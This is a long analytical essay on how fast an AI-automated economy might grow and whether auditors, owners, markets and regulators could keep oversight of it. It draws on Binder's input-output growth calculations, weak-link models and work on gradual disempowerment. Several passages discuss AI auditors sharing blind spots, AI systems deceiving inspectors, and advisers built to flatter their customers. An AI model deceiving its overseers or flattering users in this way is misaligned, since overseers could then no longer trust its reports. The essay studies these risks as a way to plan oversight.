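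In work where mistakes are dangerous, safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool that the software company Epic made to warn hospitals about sepsis. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but an outside study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Experiences like this make hospitals and regulators ask for more evidence before they rely on the next tool. Each delay gives overseers time to see what goes wrong while there are still few users. If automated factories spread in the same way, inspectors could learn from the first few before many more were built.

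But the electricity example is about existing companies that had to change. A new company that starts with AI managers has no staff to retrain and no old procedures to rewrite, and customers could move their business to it, as they do in the production web. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where a new company would need the same licences, insurance and safety record as an old one, as in medicine or aviation, and weaker for a company that makes machine parts for other automated companies.

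The lack of a visible effect from AI so far does little to settle whether it will spread slowly or is about to speed up, because the data would look much the same today in either case. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that businesses began using the current kind of AI so recently that any lasting effect would probably take years to appear in the data, and that earlier technologies sometimes took decades.

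### Harms could come before the growth

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) warns that AI could be dangerous even if growth is slow, because weak links delay its benefits but may bring the harms sooner. Large gains in output require machines to do nearly every task in the chain, whereas an attacker may need to break only one link. Jones's example is a criminal who uses an AI system that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. That attack would not require robots, new factories or a fast-growing economy.

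On the weak-link calculation, software could become free and unlimited while total output rose by about 2%. Auditors could lose track of the software industry and see nothing unusual in the national accounts. Slow overall growth would therefore protect people much better against a general industrial explosion than against automated firms in one part of the economy growing too fast to supervise.

Jones says the years before the large gains arrive should be spent preparing for them. The May slides suggest that spending a third of 1% of US GDP on AI safety, or about $100 billion, would be easy to justify, and raise the question of whether to fund it with a tax on AI chips. They also note that AI companies are unlikely to spend that much on their own because they do not bear the full cost of the risks they create. Jones admits that the whole essay "will likely prove to be incorrect on many dimensions"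 (quoted in Kling, 2026, *AI links, 8/21/2026*).

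## The case that oversight can grow as fast as the economy

Some people accept that automated firms could grow very fast but still expect people to stay in charge of them, because they doubt that the oversight lag has to stay as long as it is now. Nearly all of the pump company's one-year lag was spent waiting for the annual filing. An AI system that read the company's purchasing records every night could have warned the inspector the morning after the new compound appeared. If the inspector still took a week to order the halt, the company would have grown by about 1.5% in the meantime instead of doubling.

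People who make this case emphasize different parts of it. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the note on the industrial explosion, relies mostly on honest AI advisers and on owners keeping their property. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, relies on bargaining between AI agents. Several legal scholars think regulators can use the same tools as firms, and one of them, Orly Lobel, argues that keeping a person in every decision can make decisions worse.

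### AI auditors that grow with the firms

If an agency's inspectors can visit every plant this year, and the number of plants doubles yearly while the staff stays the same, they can visit one in eight plants after three years and one in 32 after five. AI auditors could avoid this problem, because the agency could run more copies of them as the economy grew. If checking took 1% of output when there were four plants, it would still take about 1% when there were four thousand, as long as each plant was no harder to check.

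Distance used to be another obstacle to oversight. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy, because much of the necessary knowledge is held only by people on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI weakens this argument because it turns more local know-how into data that can be sent elsewhere and lets one office process far more of that data. Some companies moved in this direction long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples.

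In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, a company has N sites and its head office can keep track of K of them. The number λ measures how much more a site manager's effort yields when head office coordinates the sites. The number α is the share of the ordinary, uncoordinated yield that the manager could achieve without head office. Central ownership is certain to do better than local ownership if

λ > (N/K) · (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)).

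If a head office can track only ten of its 100 sites and α = 0.2, the formula guarantees that central ownership is better only once coordination makes effort about 12 times as productive. If AI lets the head office track all 100, coordination only has to make effort just over 20% more productive.

The same change could help a regulator, since air sensor readings could reach a government office as easily as headquarters. But the model is about companies, whose head offices own their sites, while a regulator has to make the firm share its data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect AI to produce larger firms and more concentrated industries, with more money for lobbying. They add that AI tends to do worst on rare cases with little past data, and a chemical that nobody has used in pumps before is one of those.

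The main objection to AI auditors is that they may share blind spots with the systems they audit. Suppose a company's AI overlooks one hazard in 20, and so does the auditor's. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss only one hazard in 400. If the auditor runs a copy of the company's model, they may both miss one in 20, and adding ten more copies would make no difference.

Deliberate deception would be harder to deal with than shared mistakes. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson imagines two rival countries whose AI systems are trying to make a deal. Neither system can be sure the other will keep its promise without inspecting its code and training data, and neither country will allow the inspection until someone has verified the inspector.

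Overseers could make auditors less likely to share mistakes by using models from several developers, though developers train their models on much of the same text. Davidson also hopes that AI systems will have to be truthful wherever people can check their answers, and that this will carry over to answers people can't check. While automated firms spread over several years, millions of AI systems doing research at more than 100 times human speed could improve alignment further, but only if they were honest enough at the start to do the work properly.

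People might also not want honest advisers. Davidson's most convincing argument for the other side is that AI companies might sell systems that flatter their customers, because customers prefer them. One commenter asks why political leaders so often listen to bad advisers now. Davidson grants that AI advisers might fail to warn people about a future much worse than it could have been, but thinks they would be more likely to give a warning if everyone was going to die.

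### Owners who can still replace the manager

Shareholders can already replace a company's managers without understanding the company in detail. The owners of the pump company could likewise switch to a different AI manager if the company's profits or safety record disappointed them. Davidson argues that owners would also keep most of the income. If AI systems earn no wages, a company's profits go to its owners. If they do earn wages, anyone can make more copies, so competition would push those wages down to roughly the cost of the computers they run on. If wages stayed higher than that, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people.

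Some commenters on Kulveit and colleagues' paper expect AI-run companies to keep returning most of their surplus to shareholders. Investors already buy shares in companies whose workings they barely understand.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) accepts that people could live off their investments in this way, but argues that this won't happen by default in a competitive AI economy, even if people own everything at the start. One reason for doubt is that owners may be too far from the business to judge it. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which an agent knows more than the person it acts for and may want something different. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies the economic theory of this problem, and related law, to AI agents. Owners usually deal with this problem by comparing managers' results, which works for profits but works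 badly for a hidden hazard or when the manager writes the accounts.

Critics of the owners' case also cite history. In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud pointed out that the English aristocracy had all the land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kulveit, replying to Davidson, gives the example of the British tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors collected customs for the king in the 13th century. The king used to have a say in what they collected and could spend the money, but now has very little to do with either.

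Another commenter answers that kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to others. If that is right, the history of monarchy is a better warning about violent takeover than about slow drift. The aristocrats also had no adviser who understood industry better than the industrialists did, but Davidson expects future owners to have AI systems that invest for them, as venture capitalists now do for their clients.

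Not everyone could use such an adviser well. At the time of this discussion, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic. Davidson thinks such restrictions would concentrate wealth among fewer people but would not transfer it to AI.

Owners of any kind need a state that enforces their property rights, which Davidson says is already true today. However, a worker today who loses their savings can still earn a living, while an owner who lost their capital in a fully automated economy could not. As a partial remedy, Davidson suggests that the state could give everyone some capital, paid for by taxes on AI, and let them spend only the returns. People's incomes would then depend less on the government deciding to redistribute money every year.

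### Prices, contracts and liability

Markets can respond to a problem that no single person sees as a whole. If diesel lorries make a street unpleasant, the residents could in principle charge them for using it, but finding every driver, agreeing terms and collecting the money would cost far more than the charge. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap, polluters and their neighbours could settle such disputes without a regulator. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, expects AI agents to make it cheap. A parent whose child has asthma could have an agent that quotes lorries a high price, and each lorry's agent would decide whether to pay or take another road. If a factory wanted to emit more, the agents of 10,000 residents could agree almost instantly on what to charge it. Prices would change as soon as conditions did, without waiting years for a council vote.

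One resident could still hold up a deal by demanding a very high price. Krier proposes that residents privately tell a shared program the least they would accept. The program then makes the developer a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same price if the developer accepts. Residents would therefore gain nothing by overstating their minimum, and doing so might prevent the deal. Obadia (2026), in a research programme for the British agency ARIA, likewise imagines agents that negotiate for people and check that others keep their agreements.

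The pump company's insurer could use the same methods, raising the premium the day its AI noticed the new compound in the company's records, before any inspector had heard of the problem. Courts could make the company pay for harm it caused to people it had no contract with. *Law-Following AI* proposes that the law also give AI agents duties about as broad as those of people, and require developers to design agents that obey them.

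But people can't bargain over a harm that nobody has discovered yet, and a firm can't pay more in damages than it owns. Suppose a firm worth $10 million takes a 1% risk of causing $1 billion of damage. On average, the risk causes $10 million of damage but costs the firm only $100,000, because the firm can't lose more than it's worth. It therefore has a hundredth of the incentive it should have to be careful. Compulsory insurance would help, though insurers can go bankrupt too.

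Krier concedes that bargaining can't deal with the most extreme harms. Someone who wants to release a pathogen "is not a market participant to be bargained with", so the state has to forbid and stop such acts. It also has to enforce contracts and decide who starts with which rights, such as whether a factory may pollute until someone pays it to stop. Krier calls this kind of state a "framework guarantor". The system would need less day-to-day regulation than today's but would depend just as much on a government that works.

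A reader of the essay objects on the website of its publisher, the Cosmos Institute, that the people with the best agents might win most of the bargains. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* adds that companies and states would have agents too, and could spend far more on computing for them. Krier would give everyone a basic agent at public expense, similar to a public defender. Every household would then have a voice in the negotiation, but its agent would be weaker than the company's.

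### Regulators with the same tools

Regulators could act sooner if firms could report to them more often without much extra cost. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI to do much of the work of complying with rules, such as tracking changes in the law, rewriting procedures and filing reports. They propose "automatability triggers", which would bring a rule into force only when AI could do most of the work of complying with it. In their example, a law on dangerous AI models takes effect a month after the government finds a tool that can tell which models the law covers. The tool must wrongly include no more than 1% of models, miss no more than 1%, and cost at most $10,000 per check.

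O'Keefe and Frazier admit that dangerous AI might arrive before the tool does, in which case the rule would come too late. They also say that AI can't shorten legally required waiting periods or tests that need human participants. An economy that doubles yearly would grow by 41% during a six-month wait.

To keep pace, regulators might have to let machines make some decisions without human approval. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, argues that requiring a human to make the final decision is "a flawed solution" where AI clearly does better. Lobel gives the example of airliners, which can fly with only a thousand feet of height between them if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. Lobel also supports the California governor's veto of a bill that would have required human safety operators in self-driving trucks, because a person taking over could make the roads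 less safe. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes a similar trade-off, in which human involvement made people more willing to use automated decisions but made the decisions less accurate. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, thinks agencies that used machine learning responsibly might even be more expert and more accountable to voters than they are now.

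When an autopilot has to keep two aircraft a thousand feet apart, everyone agrees what success means, and the instruments show whether it succeeded. People in the pump company's county might disagree about whether the company should build four more plants, and might not know for years who was right. Lobel's examples are therefore better evidence for automating inspections than for automating decisions about what to allow.

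Public bodies may also adopt AI much later than firms do. LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* acknowledges that many agencies lack the resources to pursue firms that break reporting rules, and that firms commonly submit inaccurate or outdated data. The US government has been trying to adopt AI faster. In April 2026 its inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI, with 1,818 deployed or being piloted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. These totals don't show how many of the systems help supervise companies.

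O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that governments could speed up the development of compliance tools by subsidising developers' computing, promising in advance to buy the tools, and giving developers early access to restricted AI models. These measures would help only if agencies also had the staff and legal powers to act on what the tools found.

### Honest systems and institutions that can act on them

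All four mechanisms need AI systems that are good enough to judge other AI systems and honest enough to report what they find. An inspector who reads an alert, a shareholder who picks a new manager and a parent whose agent bargains with lorries all have to trust an AI system. If the systems were dishonest in the same way, the mechanisms would fail together, and having four of them would add little protection.

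Davidson guesses that if developers solve alignment, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than either a few people gaining extreme power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe. Kulveit objects that this depends on what "aligned" means, because AI that merely does what its developer wants may not keep people in power. Davidson thinks handing decisions to well-aligned AI could even give people more control over events, though whether that counts as staying in charge is partly a matter of definition.

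It is unclear whom the government's own AI systems should obey. Kulveit argues that if they serve the state in general, officials will end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they serve the president personally, a republic could become a dictatorship. Davidson doubts that officials would let themselves become irrelevant, since they could see it happening and change the systems' goals.

That answer assumes that officials can still say no and that others will back them up. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) warns that isolated workers clicking "approve" would have only formal control, and that people need institutions in which they can, and often do, object and resist. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* suggests one such check, which would give Congress a say in choosing and designing any AI system that could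 do nearly all the work of a government department, much as the Senate confirms the department's head. Congress would have to act before the department depended on the system, because afterwards a refusal could leave nobody to do the work.

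## How fast a fully automated economy could double

How much faster auditors and regulators would have to work depends on how fast automated firms could grow. The pump company's yearly doubling was an assumption. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts from 2026, Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that a whole economy could double about as fast. The series estimates how quickly factories, mines and power stations could produce more of themselves if AI and robots did all the work.

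### Binder's calculation

The calculation starts from input-output tables, the official accounts of what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and his 1945 forecast of how much steel the United States would need in 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. Binder takes the 2017 US tables, which cover about 400 industries, and adds government data on the buildings and equipment each industry holds and how fast they wear out.

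If nobody consumed anything and there were no foreign trade, output would have only three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x lists what each industry produces in a year. Ax is what industries use up in production, such as the steel in a crane. Dx is the output that replaces buildings and equipment that wear out. B lists the buildings and equipment each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, so gBx is the new capital the economy must build to grow at rate g. Binder looks for the largest g that some mix of industries can sustain. This is the self-reproduction rate, also called the von Neumann growth rate after John von Neumann, the mathematician who worked out how to find it.

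With a single industry, the sum is short enough to do by hand. Suppose an economy makes nothing but machines. For every $100 of machines it makes in a year, it uses up $50 of them as parts, needs $80 of them standing in its factories, and wears out $6 of those. Then

1 = 0.50 + 0.06 + 0.80g, so g = 0.44/0.80 = 0.55.

Out of each $100 of output, the economy has $44 left to add to a capital stock of $80, which is a growth rate of 55% a year. New machines start making more machines immediately, so growth compounds continuously, and after a year the economy is 73% larger instead of 55%. At a continuous growth rate g, the doubling time is ln 2/g, which here is 0.693/0.55 years, or about 15 months.

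If the factories run 40% more hours, each $100 of output needs only about $57 of machines. Binder assumes that machines age at the same speed however many hours they run, so wear falls to about $4.30. The growth rate rises to 45.7/57.1 = 0.80 a year, and the economy doubles in about ten months.

With 400 industries the principle is the same, but no industry can outgrow its suppliers for long, so the calculation also has to find the mix of industries that grows fastest. In Binder's results, machinery rises from 1.1% of output today to 17%, primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Most consumer services disappear from the mix because they don't help build anything.

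Binder's rate measures growth in physical output, not GDP. The tables are in dollars, but they are detailed enough to stand in for tons of steel and kilowatt-hours. GDP adds goods together at market prices, which would change enormously if machines made nearly everything. For example, if the output of machines rose twentyfold while their price fell by 95%, spending on machines would not change. Binder's rate avoids this problem because every industry on the fastest path grows equally fast, so if steel, cranes and electricity all double, the total doubles whatever prices are used to add them up.

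### What the rate leaves out

Robots and computers are not free, so Binder includes them as extra capital that each industry must hold or rent. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour at $30 an hour around the clock would pay for itself in about six weeks. A data-centre server, with its share of the building and power supply, costs about $425,000 and could do the thinking for more than a hundred workers. With these costs in, the results depend mainly on how hard factories run:

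| How factories run | Growth rate g | Doubling time | Doubling time if robots and computing cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| At full capacity within present shifts | 0.72 | 1.0 years | 1.7 years |
| Around the clock, with normal stops for maintenance | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 1.5 years |
| Every hour of the year, with no stops | 1.26 | 0.55 years | 1.0 years |

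Binder expects robot factories to fall between the last two rows. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, the August essay that summarises the work, treats a tenfold rise in robot and computing costs as insignificant, but in this table such a rise lengthens the doubling time by 70% or more.

The cost of computing is the less certain of the two. It is based on the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of how much computing would match a human brain, and his plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. Binder, replying to readers as djbinder, concedes that costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a good deal, but doesn't expect this to last, because running AI keeps getting cheaper.

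Growth would also use up the best ore and oil, and factories take time to build. The next table starts from factories running around the clock and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Growth rate g | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mines and wells need twice as much capital | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Oil and gas need five times as much capital | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
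| Nuclear power replaces fossil fuels, at 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar power with four-hour batteries replaces fossil fuels, at 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| Buildings arrive a year late, equipment three months late | 0.57 | 1.2 years |
| Buildings arrive two years late, equipment six months late | 0.46 | 1.5 years |

Copper mines might need two or three times as much capital per ton over the first several doublings, but all the metals together would lower the rate by only about 0.02. Oil is the main constraint. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. The solar row is probably too optimistic, because four hours of storage would not power a factory through the night and Binder does not model transmission lines or backup power.

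Delays slow growth more when growth is fast, as the one-industry example shows. If machines take L years to start work, those starting today were ordered L years ago, when the economy was smaller. The equation becomes g = 0.80 · e^(−gL). With a delay of half a year, g drops from 0.80 to about 0.59, and the doubling time rises from ten months to 14. The effective delay is roughly half the construction time, because builders add materials gradually. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

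Binder combines doubled mining costs with average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, and gets a growth rate of 0.59 per year, or a doubling time of 1.2 years.

All these rates assume that people consume nothing. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, and the goods going to people would double just as often. A standard economic model of how much people choose to save gives a doubling time of 2.2 years once it includes the delays and mining costs. Even at that rate, a regulator who responded after a year would find an industry 37% larger than when the problem began.

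Competition might keep reinvestment high. If two countries start the same size and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first would produce about twice as much after two years. Voters might still insist on consuming more, and their choice can't be predicted from the input-output tables.

### Davidson and Hadshar's estimates

Davidson and Hadshar, in their note for the research organisation Forethought, reach a similar figure by two shorter methods. One divides the value of factories' capital by the value the factories add to their materials in a year. American manufacturing used $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 to add $2.6 trillion of value, so it would take about two years to add as much value as its capital is worth. Davidson and Hadshar then guess that very capable AI managers could make the capital two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling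 time to about a year or less. The note prints both dollar figures in billions, which must be a slip, since manufacturing makes up about a tenth of an economy that produced roughly $26 trillion that year, but this doesn't change the ratio. Both of the note's doubling-time formulas are also inverted, though its worked examples are right.

The other method starts from how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours, with the skill of the best workers, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar raise this figure to one or two years to include the cost of rushed construction and of new factories to make more robots. They then lower it to about a year to allow for cheaper engineering and management.

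Binder's numbers show the same gap: a robot pays for itself in six weeks, but the economy takes about ten months to double. Binder's method is better evidence because it counts the mines, power stations and steelworks behind each factory. The agreement between the two notes is weaker support than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their first route.

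Davidson and Hadshar expect a one-time gain from AI directing human workers before robots take over. Workers could wear cameras and microphones while an AI system watched and advised them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a gain of about twofold from more skilful work, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs, and round the product down to ten. They think this could take only a few years.

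A tenfold increase in output is probably too much to expect from existing factories. Binder's rates imply that running American plants every hour of the year would only about double their output, so most of a tenfold gain would have to come from using machines better or building more of them. The best firms produce about three times as much as the average firm, but some of them also have better equipment, which advice alone can't provide.

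Davidson and Hadshar think robots could eventually double in number within days or weeks. They expect robots to get cheaper as more are made, as most manufactured goods do, and estimate that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, and the first doubling took a year, the first three would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the three after that nine months. The total would stay under six years no matter how many doublings followed, so growth would reach some physical limit before then.

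Davidson and Hadshar look at animals to guess the limit on how fast an automated economy could double. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so machines with some kind of brain could perhaps copy themselves as fast. But flies and rats eat food made by other organisms, while robots would have to make their own steel and electricity. The extrapolation also goes from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots to 100 trillion, a billionfold increase, and Davidson and Hadshar admit that if one kind of equipment didn't get cheaper, it could hold back the rest.

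Energy also limits how fast an economy can double. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day. The panel needs ten days to produce as much energy as it took to make, so an economy running on such panels could not double in less than about a week, even if nothing else limited its growth. Davidson and Hadshar's rough note has the least evidence for its doubling time of days or weeks, and much more for its estimate of about a year with current technology.

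### Advanced chips

An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip factory in the United States raises a more specific objection in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*. Industry forecasts show capacity for making the most advanced chips growing by 14% a year. The engineer estimates that it would grow by only 17% or 18% a year over the next two or three years, even if AI could do all office work at ten times human speed and capable humanoid robots arrived at the same time. At those rates, capacity would double in a little over four years instead of a little over five.

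Chip production is limited by equipment and manufacturing time rather than by the supply of engineers and technicians. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest features on chips. Each costs about $300 million, and buyers wait 12 to 18 months for one. A silicon wafer can take months to pass through a factory, and leading-edge manufacturers have historically needed one to two years of trial runs to reduce defects. AI could analyse each run faster but would still have to wait for the wafers. Robots would add little because machines already do nearly everything in these factories except maintenance and repair. The engineer is fairly confident about the causes of delay but calls the growth figures a guess.

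A reader of Binder's first post also raised chips as a possible bottleneck. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long waiting times. However, Binder had not checked chips in detail and said a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry. Binder's calculation is for an economy that has already reorganised itself to grow, while the Samsung engineer's estimate starts from today's factories, so the two don't directly contradict each other.

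Advanced chips could limit growth even though they are a small share of costs, just as the failure of a cheap rubber seal destroyed the Challenger space shuttle. Whether they do depends on whether the economy can grow for a while without more of them. Suppose it started with ten times as many chips as it needed and doubled every year, while the number of chips doubled every 4.2 years. The surplus would run out after a little more than four years. But AI software has been doubling in efficiency at least once a year, according to Davidson and Hadshar. If that continued, the same chips could direct twice as many robots each year, and the shortage might never arrive.

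ASML's production would be an early sign, and the engineer would reconsider if AI helped the company make more than 200 of its most advanced machines a year within two years. At the height of the covid boom, ASML could meet only about half of demand, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*. It then prepared extra capacity, which it is now bringing into use. Its chief executive has promised investors to avoid becoming the bottleneck again "by all possible means".

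### Why the weak-link forecasts are so much slower

Jones and Tonetti's simulations, in which tasks that stay slow hold back total output, mostly show growth of a few per cent a year. But their weak-link formula, 1/(1−s), gives 20 when s is 95%, which matches Binder's calculation. Binder expects that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. An economy that doubled every year would take a little over four years to grow that much, and one that doubled every 20 months would take about seven.

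After that, growth would have to slow unless machines had learned the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they set at 0.5% a year. Binder thinks that by the time the economy was twenty times larger, it would probably be possible to automate them.

The twentyfold figure depends on workers changing jobs. If nobody moved, output would rise only 3.6-fold at Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity of substitution, σ = 0.3, which is less than two doublings. The actual increase would probably be somewhere in between. The Samsung engineer notes that entry-level technicians in the chip industry need eight to ten weeks of training and fully qualified ones about two years. An economy that doubled every year would grow fourfold in the time it takes to fully train a technician.

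The two sides also have different tasks in mind. Jones and Tonetti list tasks people may keep doing for decades: comforting a patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Of these, only the rewiring and perhaps the negotiating would slow down a robot factory. Binder argues that machines can build machines just as fast whether or not AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters.

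Bayesian Investor goes further and argues that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links are things like energy instead of human labour. On this view, nearly all of the disagreement is about whether general-purpose robots arrive around 2030 or in the 2040s or later, which is how Bayesian Investor reads Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation.

Jones and Tonetti's model also assumes that new ideas improve machines equally at every task. Coey (2026) points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that companies would have strong reasons to aim research at whichever tasks were holding them up. Coey admits that suggesting such changes to the model is much easier than building them in. Targeted research would help most with bottlenecks that remain only because nobody has tried very hard to remove them, and less with trial runs that take months regardless of effort.

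How fast an automated economy grows also depends on how much of its output people consume instead of reinvesting. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy always invests 20% of its output and starts with capital worth 2.5 years of output, which wears out at 5% a year. If machines did every task at that ratio of capital to output and never improved, the economy would grow by 0.20/2.5 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If it reinvested everything, it would grow by 1/2.5 − 0.05, or 35% a year, and double in about two years. So even full automation would not produce an industrial explosion if people kept consuming four-fifths of output and technology stood still. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth does explode under full automation because machines keep improving.

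Binder expects demand to last a long time, since giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But if output doubled every year, it would grow tenfold in a little over three years. After that, the boom would have to depend on new kinds of goods, or on firms and countries building to compete with each other.

The two sides also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti forecast GDP, in which goods count for less as they become cheap, while Binder counts the goods. Both could therefore be right about the same economy, with the number of factories doubling every year while GDP grows far more slowly. Oversight would then be harder to fund, because governments would have many more factories to inspect each year but would pay inspectors out of taxes on incomes and sales, which follow GDP more closely.

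Most economists who study full automation don't dispute that its effects would be dramatic. Trammell and Korinek review growth models and find that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate even if machines did no research. Binder concludes that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation won't happen. That is mostly right, but growth could also be slow because consumption is high, or because humans still do a few tasks in industries where workers can't easily move.

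Researchers could settle much of this with better evidence on the share of tasks that people still do in the industries that make capital goods, such as construction, machinery, metals and electronics. Jones and Tonetti's estimate from ChatGPT covers all private business, including shops and offices. Researchers could instead count the hours people work in the newest plants and at their suppliers, including the crews who install and repair the machines. They could then see whether hours per unit of output keep falling or level off. If they level off, the number of available workers would limit output. Chip factories would be a good place to start, because almost all the work that people still do there is maintenance and repair.

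## How long the build-up from today's economy would take

Even after machines could do all the work, an economy would need time to build up before it started doubling every year. Binder's figure of yearly doubling applies to an economy that already makes mostly machinery, metals and buildings, whereas the American economy today makes mostly services and consumer goods. Nobody can build robot factories quickly until there are more machine tools, however good the robots are. Binder estimates that even if full automation were possible today, electricity output would take about four years to double, and then another two to double again.

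### A simple model of the first doubling

Suppose investors set up an automated sector, where robots build more robots and factories, alongside the ordinary economy. The ordinary economy produces Y a year, stays the same size, and hands over a fraction f of its output each year. The automated sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K grows at the self-reproduction rate g, plus whatever arrives from outside:

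dK/dt = gK + fY.

If the sector starts with nothing, its capital after t years is

K = (fY/g) · (e^(gt) − 1).

The sector needs k dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, so it produces as much as the whole ordinary economy when K = kY. Total output has then doubled. Setting the two expressions for K equal and solving for t gives

t = (1/g) · ln(1 + gk/f).

Americans invest about 18% of GDP, and about 13% of GDP goes into physical things such as buildings and equipment, so Binder takes 13% as the rough upper limit for f. With g = 0.56, Binder's rate for factories that keep their present hours, and k = 2.5, about the American ratio today, gk/f is 1.4/0.13, or 10.8. The first doubling takes ln(11.8)/0.56, or 4.4 years. Binder's own answer is about five years. The table gives the time in years for other values.

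| Share of GDP going to the automated sector | Robots and computing cost ten times as much (g = 0.33) | Factories keep present hours (g = 0.56) | Factories run around the clock (g = 0.79) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.0 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| 1% | 13.4 | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| 0.1% | 20.4 | 12.9 | 9.6 |

The build-up time depends on the logarithm of the share, so cutting the share by a factor of ten adds only about four years at g = 0.56. A few rich investors could therefore start the process without much help from everyone else, though they would have to wait longer.

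The top row is a little optimistic because the 13% includes current spending on replacing worn-out buildings and machines. An economy that diverted all of it would start to shrink. If it diverted half, the first doubling would take about 5.6 years at present factory hours.

### Why electricity would double last

The simple model also treats all output as interchangeable, although many goods and services can't be used to build factories. Binder's fuller model covers 71 industries, none of which can produce more than its installed equipment allows. In it, a planner aims for the fastest possible economic growth while people's consumption and foreign trade stay as they are now.

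The planner's final goal hardly changes the best plan for most of the period. Someone who wanted as many shoes as possible ten years from now should spend most of the decade building machines and switch to shoes near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because on a long journey the motorway is faster even if it is slightly out of the way.

On this path, machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Construction takes somewhat longer, and utilities (electricity and gas) take longest. Utilities are already a large industry, so the economy has less spare capacity to redirect towards them, and power stations need a lot of capital for what they produce. Binder measures the economy's size by its utilities because every other industry needs energy.

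| Assumptions | Years until energy output first doubles | Years for the second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Present factory hours, no building delays | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Around the clock, no building delays | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Around the clock, half of GDP reinvested, no building delays | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Around the clock, half of GDP reinvested, half-year delays | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Around the clock, 30% of GDP reinvested, half-year delays | 5.3 | 3.2 |
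| Around the clock, 30% of GDP reinvested, one-year delays | 6.7 | more than 3.3 |

In the first two rows, people consume no more than they do today. Binder thinks four to five years is the most plausible range for the first doubling. The second doubling is faster because by then the economy has mostly finished changing what it makes.

Reinvesting more than about 70% of GDP would not shorten the build-up, because the industries that make equipment can only expand so fast. Scrapping unneeded buildings for parts would save a few months at most. Most of the surplus is housing, which is occupied and of little use for building factories.

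Running factories around the clock makes a big difference, but in the first year or two there would be few robots to work the extra shifts. Owners would have to find people willing to work nights and weekends, as they did in the Second World War. If they couldn't, the start would look more like the first row of the table.

The planner is also idealised. Real investors would make mistakes, wait to see whether the first factories worked, and compete for the same cranes. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum comments that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That seems fair, because the model finds the shortest build-up its assumptions allow, which doesn't show that anyone would choose it.

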